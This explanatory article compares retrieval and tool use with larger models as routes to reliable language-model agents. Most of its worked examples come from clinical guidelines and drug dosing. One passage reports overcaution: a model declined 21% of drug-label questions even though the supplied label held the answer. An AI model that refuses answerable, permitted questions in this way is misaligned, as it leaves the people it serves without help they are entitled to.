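# Tool use and guideline lookup versus larger models as routes to reliable language-model agents

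## What is being compared, and what counts as reliability?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. People now use such models to book flights, change software and suggest medical treatment, where a wrong answer costs money or does harm. Developers have two broad ways to make the answers more dependable. They can connect the model to outside sources (clinical guidelines, databases, calculators, company policies) and have it use what they return. Or they can train a larger and better model and rely on what it has learned. Most systems do some of both, so the practical dispute is about which contributes more to reliability.

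### One changed guideline

A guideline, here, means an authoritative written statement of what to do, from either a medical body or a company. On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. For patients with raised liver enzymes, it lowered the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) at which they should get treatment from 20,000 international units per millilitre to 2,000. A few days later Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, five invented patient cases. One was a 36-year-old man with raised enzymes and a viral load of 3,000, which is above the new threshold but below the old one.

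The team asked about each patient twice, first with the case description alone and then with the full text of the 2024 guideline attached. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with that guideline. For GPT-4, 18 of 35 judgements (51%) found agreement without the guideline attached, and 32 of 35 (91%) found agreement with it. Without the attached text, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 guideline.

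The study is small, and the team picked all five cases because the rules had changed, so the 51% figure doesn't measure GPT-4's performance on medicine in general. GPT-4 is also long obsolete, but later models have the same kind of gap because developers stop collecting training data at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and release the model later. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024 (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*), so its newest training data was ten months old at release.

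A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its weights. A model answers closed-book when it relies on this knowledge alone, and open-book when it also has sources available. The attached guideline became part of GPT-4's context, which is all the text the model can use when it produces the next word.

In the hepatitis study, a person chose the right document. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates that step. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. With tool calls, the model starts the search itself by writing structured text, such as a query in a fixed format. The surrounding software then runs the search or calculation and returns the result. An agent is a language model that works in a loop of reasoning, calling tools and reading results until a task is done. *Agentic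 Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that runs the loop and handles the tools. An agent with the 36-year-old's case might search for the current WHO guideline, find the threshold, compare it with 3,000, and use a calculator to work out a liver-fibrosis score before answering. A 2025 oncology agent worked roughly this way and also had tools for reading scans.

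Most of these techniques arrived within about three years. Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and gave references for its answers. MRKL (2022) routed sub-tasks to search engines, calculators and databases. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, compares the language model in that design to a foreman. ReAct, also from 2022, alternated written reasoning with tool calls so that each result could inform the next step. Researchers trained Toolformer (2023) to determine when a tool call would help, starting from a handful of demonstrations.

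### The argument for lookup

The WHO's revision took one new document. Nobody had to retrain GPT-4 for its answers to change; somebody attached a file.

Withdrawn advice shows the advantage of lookup more clearly than new advice does. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendation of the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for that use. A model that learned the older text may still propose the drug and support it with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the error hard to spot. An operator can delete an outdated page from a document store. Researchers can edit single facts in a model's weights, but whether such an edit carries through to related questions is a separate research problem.

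Lookup also leaves steps that people can inspect. Nowaczyk argues that "reliability is, first and foremost, an architectural property", and gives the example of an agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When an overheating alert arrives, the model proposes an explanation and some tool calls. Separate code checks each call against a fixed format and a list of permissions, runs a simulation, and lets through only reversible commands. If any check fails, the system takes no action and alerts a person. An engineer can see from the log which check stopped a bad guess. Similarly, a physician can open the page cited in a medical answer and look for the threshold.

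Taken to its extreme, this argument favours a model deliberately built with little factual knowledge. In *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this the "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability. Goedecke, who writes a blog on software and language models, suggests giving such a model tools to look up the facts it lacks.

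### The argument for scale

A model that looks up a guideline still has to interpret it correctly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline and asked for the updated recommendation. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers, but only 77.9% included every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose or the patients it applied to. For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%.

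GPT-5 graded the answers, and two physicians who checked 300 of them were somewhat stricter. Incomplete answers were often harmless, but 61 of the 144 that the physicians judged incomplete were clinically incorrect. Two systems with the same document can differ by 19 points in how fully they apply it, so retrieval cannot remove the dependence on the model.

A larger model also stores more facts, up to limits that theorists have tried to determine, and so needs fewer lookups. Each skipped lookup removes a chance for a search to miss the right source, return an old version instead of the current one, or fail because an interface breaks. When sources disagree, a well-informed model should be better able to recognise the outdated one.

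The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models benefit more from search. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, connected two models to two sets of search tools and asked about current guidelines. With the ToolUniverse toolkit, GPT-5 gained 5.6 percentage points and the older GPT-4.1 lost 1.2. With Biomni, GPT-5 lost 3.15 points and GPT-4.1 gained 1.1. Two models and two toolkits are too few to conclude much from, but these results do not fit a simple rule that stronger models benefit more.

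Supporters of scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs that searched deeply overtook programs with hand-coded chess understanding, and the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this reading, the checkers and permission lists in Nowaczyk's design are also hand-built structures that better models will make unnecessary.

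Sutton's essay supports the case for larger models less directly than its reputation suggests. It favors two methods that keep improving with computation, search and learning. Sutton uses "search" to mean trying out sequences of moves, as a chess program does, so the essay doesn't directly support guideline lookup either. He objects to knowledge that researchers build into the agent, which hardly describes a guideline in a separate file. He ends by saying he wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to store all of medicine in a model's weights.

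### What "larger" covers

"Scale" in this debate usually combines parameter count, the amount and quality of training data, reasoning time (how much working-out the model writes before it answers), and post-training (the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or decline a question). A new flagship model tends to differ from its predecessor in all four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-4B also differ in all four, and Zeng and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, so the 19-point gap between the two models does not measure the effect of parameter count.

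Comparisons within one family of models come closer to isolating the effect of size. In the same experiment, going from 4 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family raised the share of fully updated answers by 4.7 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion in the Llama 3.1 family raised it by about 9. The larger of two Mistral models did slightly worse than the smaller. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, beat every other open model in the test, including the 70-billion Llama. No within-family comparison showed a statistically significant narrowing of the gap between reflecting a change and applying all of it. These figures don't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining lead comes from more parameters and how much from training.

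### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It distinguishes consistency over repeated runs, robustness to rewording and tool faults, predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success) and safety (how bad the failures are). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. For the choice between lookup and scale, six narrower quantities matter most: accuracy, the share of wrong answers among those attempted, abstention, how up to date the answers are, traceability and consistency.

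Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown. A test by Guan and colleagues shows how the two interact. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a real difference between an older and a newer guideline. One option matched the current guideline, one matched the outdated one, two were plausible but wrong, and the last was "I don't know". The table gives results for five models without tools, in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out abstentions and invalid answers.

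| Model | Correct | Outdated | Other wrong | Invalid | "I don't know" | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 9.1 | 36.7 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 20 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen is 13 points more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter version. But the larger model declined almost a third of the questions, and was wrong less often when it did answer. Which is more reliable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The comparison also depends on how invalid answers are counted. GPT-4o appears less error-prone than GPT-4.1 in the last column, but both have an error rate of 29% if invalid answers count as errors.

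Currency is whether an answer reflects the guideline now in force. When GPT-5 answered wrongly in this test, it chose the superseded recommendation 84% of the time, although that was only one of the three wrong options. Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy falls gradually as guidelines get newer, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. They suggest this is because recent guidelines appear less often in the training text than old, much-cited ones. If so, a model can be out of date even about documents published before its cutoff.

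Traceability means that a reader can follow an answer back to a source that exists and supports it. A citation alone does not guarantee this. In the neurology test of *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, most of the references the models gave contained wrong or invented bibliographic details.

Measuring consistency takes repeated runs, because the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test with written company policies, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run tests and keep the version that works. Pass^k is better suited to customer service, because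 an airline passenger who wants a refund deals with one attempt and the airline needs nearly all such attempts to succeed.

Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Over eight independent attempts, pass@8 is practically 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 43%. To estimate the measure from real runs, an evaluator tries a task *n* times, counts *c* successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains no failure:

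$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 2, that is 36/45, or 80%.

The 43% figure assumes that failures are spread evenly across tasks. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 2%, so many of the failures must have come from particular hard tasks.

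Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate *p* they compute $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Across 15 models, they found that larger ones were generally better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their results more closely, but smaller ones were often as consistent or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. A model that has stored a wrong fact, such as the 2015 hepatitis threshold, and repeats it in all eight runs gets a perfect consistency score on that question but a pass^8 of zero.

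## How does an agent look up a guideline and use it?

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent what dose of tramadol to give a patient with poor kidney function. Tramadol is an opioid painkiller that leaves the body partly through the kidneys, so a standard dose can build up to a harmful level when they work badly. The patient is a 78-year-old woman who is 62 inches (157 cm) tall and weighs 60 kg. Her last blood test showed 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out.

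The hospital's guideline, which is invented, as is the patient, has a rule for people whose creatinine clearance (an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood) is below 30 millilitres per minute. They may take ordinary tablets every 12 hours, up to 200 mg a day, but cannot take extended-release tablets. To get from the doctor's question to that rule, the agent has to search, check and calculate, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

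### Preparing the documents

Before anyone asks a question, software converts the hospital's guidelines from web pages and PDFs into plain text and cuts the text into passages. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens per passage (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlap by 10–15%, so a rule near a cut is more likely to appear whole in one of them. The software can also cut at a document's own headings. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) did this with 700 US drug labels, the official prescribing documents. The average label had about 7,700 tokens and produced 46 passages.

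Cutting can separate a rule from the words that limit it. If a table of kidney limits is cut off from its heading, "Extended-release tablets", the agent may find the table and apply it to ordinary tablets. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with questions about scientific papers. Each question identified its paper only by an author's surname or a few words of the title, which most paragraphs of a paper don't contain. Adding each paper's title and abstract back to the retrieved paragraphs raised the scores of four of five frontier models, though on only 38 questions.

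A document store also has a cutoff date. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches a 16 July 2025 copy of guidelines from NICE, the UK body that issues clinical guidance. The system can't return later changes until somebody downloads the guidelines again.

To allow search by meaning, a separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a query arrives, the same network turns it into a vector too, and the software compares the query *q* with each passage *d* by cosine similarity:

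$$\cos(\vec q,\vec d)=\frac{\vec q\cdot\vec d}{\|\vec q\|\,\|\vec d\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction affects the score. With two-number vectors, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. The software returns the passages with the highest scores. A high score means that a passage resembles the query, but the passage may not answer it. A passage on tramadol in liver disease, or last year's version of the right page, may score nearly as high as the current passage on kidney disease.

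### Deciding to search and writing the query

The simplest systems search for every question. Others search only when a measure of the model's uncertainty exceeds a set level. Self-RAG, a 2023 method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, trains the model to write a special marker mid-answer when it needs more evidence. Searching selectively saves time and money, but it relies on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. GPT-4's use of the 2015 hepatitis threshold is the kind of error these methods could easily miss. For drug doses, an operator can avoid this problem by requiring a lookup every time.

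Our agent needs the patient's creatinine value as well as the guideline. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a test of agents that work with patient records, includes a typical call, `Observation.search(code=Potassium)`, which returns 5.2 mEq/L, slightly above the normal range of 3.3 to 5.1. A call for creatinine would look similar. If a call has missing or badly typed fields, the checking code in Nowaczyk's design sends back an error that the model can act on.

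The doctor's words may make a poor query. "What can she have for the pain, her kidneys are bad" shares almost no words with a dosing guideline, so the model rewrites it as something like "tramadol dose renal impairment creatinine clearance", perhaps in several versions. In a technique called HyDE, the model guesses an answer and searches with the guess. This can find the right page even if the guessed numbers are wrong, because an invented dosing paragraph resembles the real one more than a question does.

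### Searching, and searching again

Embeddings are good at matching synonyms such as "bad kidneys" and "renal impairment", while keyword search is better at exact drug names, codes and numbers. The standard keyword method, BM25, dates from the 1990s and scores a passage by adding up points for each query word it contains. Rare words have more weight. A word's weight is proportional to log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* the number containing the word. In a store of 10,000 passages, "tramadol" might occur in 10 and "dose" in 5,000, which gives them weights of 6.9 and 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs *f* times has its weight multiplied by 2.5*f*/(*f* + 1.5) under typical settings, which is 1 for one occurrence, 1.9 for five and never more than 2.5. Longer passages get a lower score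 for the same matches.

Hybrid search runs both methods and combines their scores. Xiong and colleagues compared the approaches by recall@k, the share of the needed passages that appear among the top *k* results. The table shows their results, in percent, for questions whose answers are in a single section of a drug label.

| Search method | First result | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 55.8 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
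| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 42.3 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| Hybrid, equal weights | 58.0 | 76.0 | 80.8 |

MiniLM is a small embedding model from 2020, so the table doesn't show that keyword search beats the best embeddings now available. The hybrid's top ten results still left out about a fifth of the needed passages. Some of those misses are probably harmless, because drug labels repeat important facts and the test accepted only the passage each question was written from.

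Many systems then rerank the results. An embedding model processes the query and the passage separately, which is fast because the passage vectors already exist. A reranker processes them together and can detect, for instance, that the query is about ordinary tablets and the passage is about extended-release ones. Reranking is too slow for a whole document store. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest reranking about a hundred results and giving the language model the best six to twelve.

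One search is often not enough. The passage with the tramadol limit might refer to an appendix for the method of estimating creatinine clearance. Nothing in the doctor's question would have led to that appendix, so the agent has to read the first result before it can write the second query. Banerjee and colleagues tested single searches on questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. They used plain embedding search without query rewriting, hybrid scoring or follow-up searches, so better pipelines should do better. Still, the gap is a reason not to count a search as successful just because it found something relevant.

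### From the passage to a dose

Once the agent has the rule, it has to check that the rule applies to this patient. The drug and type of tablet must match, the patient must be an adult with a clearance on the relevant side of 30, and the rule must be the current version. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check on 28 models in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. Some questions described a single fixed patient. Others came in pairs that differed in a detail, such as age or kidney function, that changed whether a safety rule applied. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the paired ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of pairs.

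Most of the models were worse at dropping a warning than at raising one. Their written explanations often mentioned the changed detail, but their answers kept the old warning. Such a model might recommend the restricted tramadol dose for a patient with healthy kidneys and leave her in pain. The models in this test answered from memory, and retrieving a passage with the explicit threshold may make it easier to check whether a warning applies.

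For our patient the check depends on a calculation. The usual estimate is the Cockcroft–Gault equation:

$$\text{clearance}=\frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight in kg}}{72\times\text{creatinine in mg/dL}}\quad(\times\,0.85\text{ for women})$$

*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) gives this equation as an example of a skill, a short written procedure that an agent can look up like any other document. The first step is to calculate the patient's ideal weight, which for a woman is 45.5 kg plus 2.3 kg for every inch of height over 60. Suppose the hospital's appendix also asks for ideal weight. Our patient's is 50.1 kg, which gives a clearance of 26, so the restricted dose applies. If the agent used her actual weight of 60 kg, or used her ideal weight but forgot the factor of 0.85, the result would be 31. Either mistake would put her above the threshold and on the standard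 dose, even if the agent's citation was correct. A calculator tool prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the agent still has to give it the right weight.

The final answer should give the limit for ordinary tablets, warn against extended-release ones, and cite the guideline passage, the appendix and the dated blood test as evidence. Models often leave out part of this. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant lines in a long text, GPT-4o cited the main one 71% of the time and the supporting one 21% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99% of the time. Asking for line numbers also raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but it did not improve the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

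### Passages, whole documents and programs

The agent could also read the entire tramadol guideline instead of searching passages cut from it, since many models can now take in hundreds of thousands of tokens. This avoids the risk that a search misses the appendix, and it keeps every table with its heading.

Studies seem to disagree on whether this works better. Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 60% of their news questions correctly from ten retrieved passages, and 86% when it had the full text of the needed articles plus 20 others. That comparison favours full text, because the search had to cover all 609 articles while the full-text condition guaranteed that the right ones were present. When both methods drew on the same eleven scientific papers, full text still scored higher for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiong and colleagues, however, found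 that GPT-5.2 answered 82% of single-section questions correctly when given only the right passage and 54% when given the whole label. Accuracy was lower on longer labels. Part of the loss came from excessive caution, since GPT-5.2 declined 21% of these questions when given the whole label, although it contained the answer.

The two results are compatible because the passages were chosen differently. Xiong and colleagues supplied the correct passage, whereas Banerjee and colleagues relied on a search that often failed. A short excerpt probably works better than the whole document when it is correct, but often works worse when it lacks something. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, full text also worked better than multi-step retrieval, provided that the model could handle the length. Accuracy fell on longer books with every method.

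Agents can also navigate a document by reading the table of contents and opening the relevant chapter. According to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), an earlier system of this type did better than ordinary retrieval on single-subject collections with a clear hierarchy, but not on pools of unrelated facts. A clinical guideline with numbered sections looks more like the single-subject collections.

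A third approach turns the rules into a program. The method in *MedGuideX* (2026) starts with a language model that picks out each recommendation's population, condition, action and exceptions. It converts each recommendation into a decision tree and the tree into a Python function, then checks the function on sample inputs. The tramadol rule would come out roughly like this:

```
def tramadol_rule(clearance, tablet):
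    if clearance >= 30:
        return "standard dosing"
    if tablet == "extended-release":
        return "do not use"
    return "every 12 hours, at most 200 mg a day"
```

The function gives the same result every time, and a pharmacist can check it in a minute. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared programs like this with small language models (7 to 8 billion parameters) applying the same rules. In one lung-cancer test, both started from identical patient data and chose among nine treatment scenarios. The program matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, and the best model set-up did so in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step changed little (58.3%), and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35.4%. On a looser measure, which required only the right group of scenarios, step-by-step reasoning and the program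 tied at 94.2%. So when the model reasoned step by step and chose the wrong scenario, it had usually still found the right group.

The program still needed a language model to read the patient record. When the model filled in fixed fields for each fact and separate code worked out the cancer stage, the program matched the clinicians' plans 67.0% of the time. When the model wrote a free-text summary and guessed the stage itself, the match rate was 24.7%. Lu and colleagues also used much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the rules. They didn't test whether models of that strength could apply the guideline on their own as well as the program does.

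Many recommendations can't be turned into code. *MedGuideX* discards those without a concrete action or a clear condition, which would rule out advice such as "take the patient's preferences into account". Also, when a guideline changes, somebody has to rewrite and retest the function, while a document store needs only the new file. For the tramadol question, a program seems best for applying the threshold, and search for finding the rule and handling the rest of the question.

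### Training a model to search

Early tool-using agents relied mostly on instructions and a few examples. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained open Qwen2.5 models this way on questions that people had typed into Google.

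The model made eight attempts at each question, with up to six searches per attempt. An attempt earned 0.8 points if its final answer exactly matched the known one, and up to 0.2 for using the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

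If two attempts score 1 and six score 0.2, the two successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the text of the successful attempts, including their search queries, more likely and the text of the other six less likely. Nobody has to label individual queries as good or bad. The update skips the retrieved documents, because the model didn't write them and should not learn to imitate them.

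At the start of training, a model this small rarely searches well enough to earn any reward. Ye and colleagues therefore put three worked examples in the prompt, later cut them to two, and then removed them. Adding a stage with one example lowered the score on a set of multi-step questions from 53.6% to 26.8%, apparently because the model learned to stop searching too early.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model could answer questions such as "When did the president who set the two-term precedent take office?" It searched for the precedent, found George Washington, and then searched for his inauguration date. Across five question sets, the model averaged 19.8% correct without tools, 27.7% with standard retrieval and 49.1% after the training. The 3-billion version reached 40.2% and the 14-billion version 51.8%, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters helped much less than going from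 3 to 7 billion.

Rewards also shape how often a model searches. In this set-up, an attempt without any search lost 0.02 points, which slightly encourages the model to look up even what it already knows. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that shrinks with each extra call. An agent that solves *q* parts of a task with *p* tool calls earns 2*q*/(*p* + 1). Solving two parts earns 1.33 with two calls and 0.67 with five. The training used simulated environments, including some where one tool's answer supplies the input for the next. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tool-use tests rose from 31 to 45.

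### When lookup pays

Four numbers determine whether lookup raises accuracy on a given type of question. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds the right passage, and *u* the chance that the model then uses it correctly. Let *b* be the model's accuracy when the search fails, and *m* its closed-book accuracy. The search succeeds with probability *r* and fails with probability 1 − *r*, so overall accuracy with lookup is *r*·*u* + (1 − *r*)·*b*. Lookup helps only if

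$$r\,u+(1-r)\,b>m$$

A model may know little about a subject, such as one hospital's own dosing rules. With *r* = 0.85, *u* = 0.97, *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.4, its accuracy with lookup is 0.82 + 0.03 = 0.85, more than double the closed-book figure of 0.4. If the model instead knows the subject well, perhaps because the rule is famous, lookup may not help. With the same *r* and *u* but *b* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.9, accuracy with lookup is 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90, the same as without it.

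As long as *u* is larger than *b*, the condition can be rearranged to show how good the search has to be:

$$r>\frac{m-b}{u-b}$$

Search helps the first model if it succeeds more than 26% of the time, but the threshold for the second model is 85%.

In both cases *b* is lower than *m*, so the model is less accurate after a failed search than with no search. This can happen when the model relies on a wrong passage that looks similar to the right one, such as the extended-release table. If the model could recognise the failure and fall back on its own knowledge, *b* would equal *m*, and lookup would help whenever *u* is greater than *m*. In the second case, accuracy would rise from 0.90 to about 0.96 with the same search engine. For a well-informed model, learning to ignore bad results can improve accuracy as much as better search does.

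The drug-label study by Xiong and colleagues gives an idea of realistic values. On single-section questions, GPT-5.2 was 29% accurate closed-book and 82% accurate with the right passage, and hybrid search put that passage in the top ten about 81% of the time. Even if every failed search led to a wrong answer, accuracy with lookup would be about 66% (0.81 × 0.82), so lookup should improve accuracy here. This is a rough estimate, since the 82% comes from a test without nine other passages to distract the model. A good passage can also make up for much of a weak memory. Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 0.2% closed-book to 78% with the right passage, four points behind GPT-5.2.

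The formula uses averages, which can mislead if the search fails on the same questions the model doesn't know. It also treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. Suppose the first agent could tell when its search had failed and declined to answer in those cases. Its accuracy would drop from 85% to 82%, but its share of wrong answers would fall from about 15% to under 3%. If the second agent did the same, it would also answer under 3% of questions wrongly, compared with 10% closed-book, but it would leave 15% unanswered. For a drug dose, many hospitals would accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer wrong answers.

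## How much can a model store in its weights?

In the formula above, lookup is worthwhile when a model's closed-book accuracy *m* is low. A model's fixed number of parameters is one limit on *m*, because its weights can hold only a certain amount of information. Several teams have measured that amount, and theorists have worked out how access to a database changes the number of parameters a model needs.

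These studies measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of *V* equally likely values takes log₂ *V* bits, so a birthday, which can fall on any of 365 days, takes about 8.5 bits. Most of these studies break knowledge into triples of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (France, capital, Paris), and count the bits needed to pick the right value.

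### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew the details at random, so they knew how much information the biographies contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. Birth city, university, field of study and employer together took another 31 bits. The work city added almost nothing because it followed from the employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

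Models stored about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes, shapes and datasets, as long as training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished model's parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When training mixed seven parts junk text with one part useful text, and showed each useful fact 100 times, capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold. With a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, it fell only twofold.

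At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, though they estimated rather than measured the information in those 20.5 billion words.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings in place of biographies. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits did not store data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter, using random labels and a different family of small models. This was the most those models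 stored over a limited range of dataset sizes, so their capacity may be higher.

The estimates differ by almost a factor of five, and the amount stored per parameter depends on the model, the training and what counts as stored. But in all three studies, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### A billion facts

Suppose a developer wants a model to store a billion facts, and the value of each fact is one of about a million equally likely options. Each fact then takes about 20 bits, for a total of about 20 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs about 10 billion parameters. This assumes that the facts are independent, that each one appears about 1,000 times in training, and that the weights store nothing else, not even grammar.

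Estimates of how much a model can store vary a lot with the assumptions. The first row of the table below uses the figure from Morris and colleagues, and the other rows use figures from Allen-Zhu and Li.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, trained until storage levels off | 3.6 | 5.6 billion |
| Each fact shown 1,000 times | 2 | 10 billion |
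| Each fact shown 100 times | 1 | 20 billion |
| Shown 1,000 times, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 29 billion |
| Shown 100 times among seven parts junk | 0.05 | 400 billion |

Real facts also seem hard to store. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a commercial table of 10 million companies with 22 fields each, such as founding date and legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could recall with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with model size. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, quickly at first, and levelled off at around 1,000 passes. Below about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts to that standard.

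The team repeated the test with facts from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion entries. They estimated that memorising all of it in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, compared with 10 in the example above. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had about 300 million parameters outside its word embeddings. Open models with more than a trillion parameters now exist, so size alone no longer rules this out. The hundred passes may be the harder requirement, because ordinary training goes through most of its text about once.

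### Why storage grows with size

The link between facts and parameters follows from a counting argument. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. If there are *F* facts and each could take any of *V* values, there are $V^F$ possible sets of facts. A type of model that can learn any of these sets needs at least one setting for each, so $2^{bP}\ge V^F$. Taking logarithms gives

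$$P\ \ge\ \frac{F\log_2 V}{b}$$

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a version of the bound in which attributes can have different numbers of values. The bound holds for any architecture and training method. It is loose, because parameters usually have 16 or 32 bits during training, while the measured capacity is closer to 2 bits per parameter.

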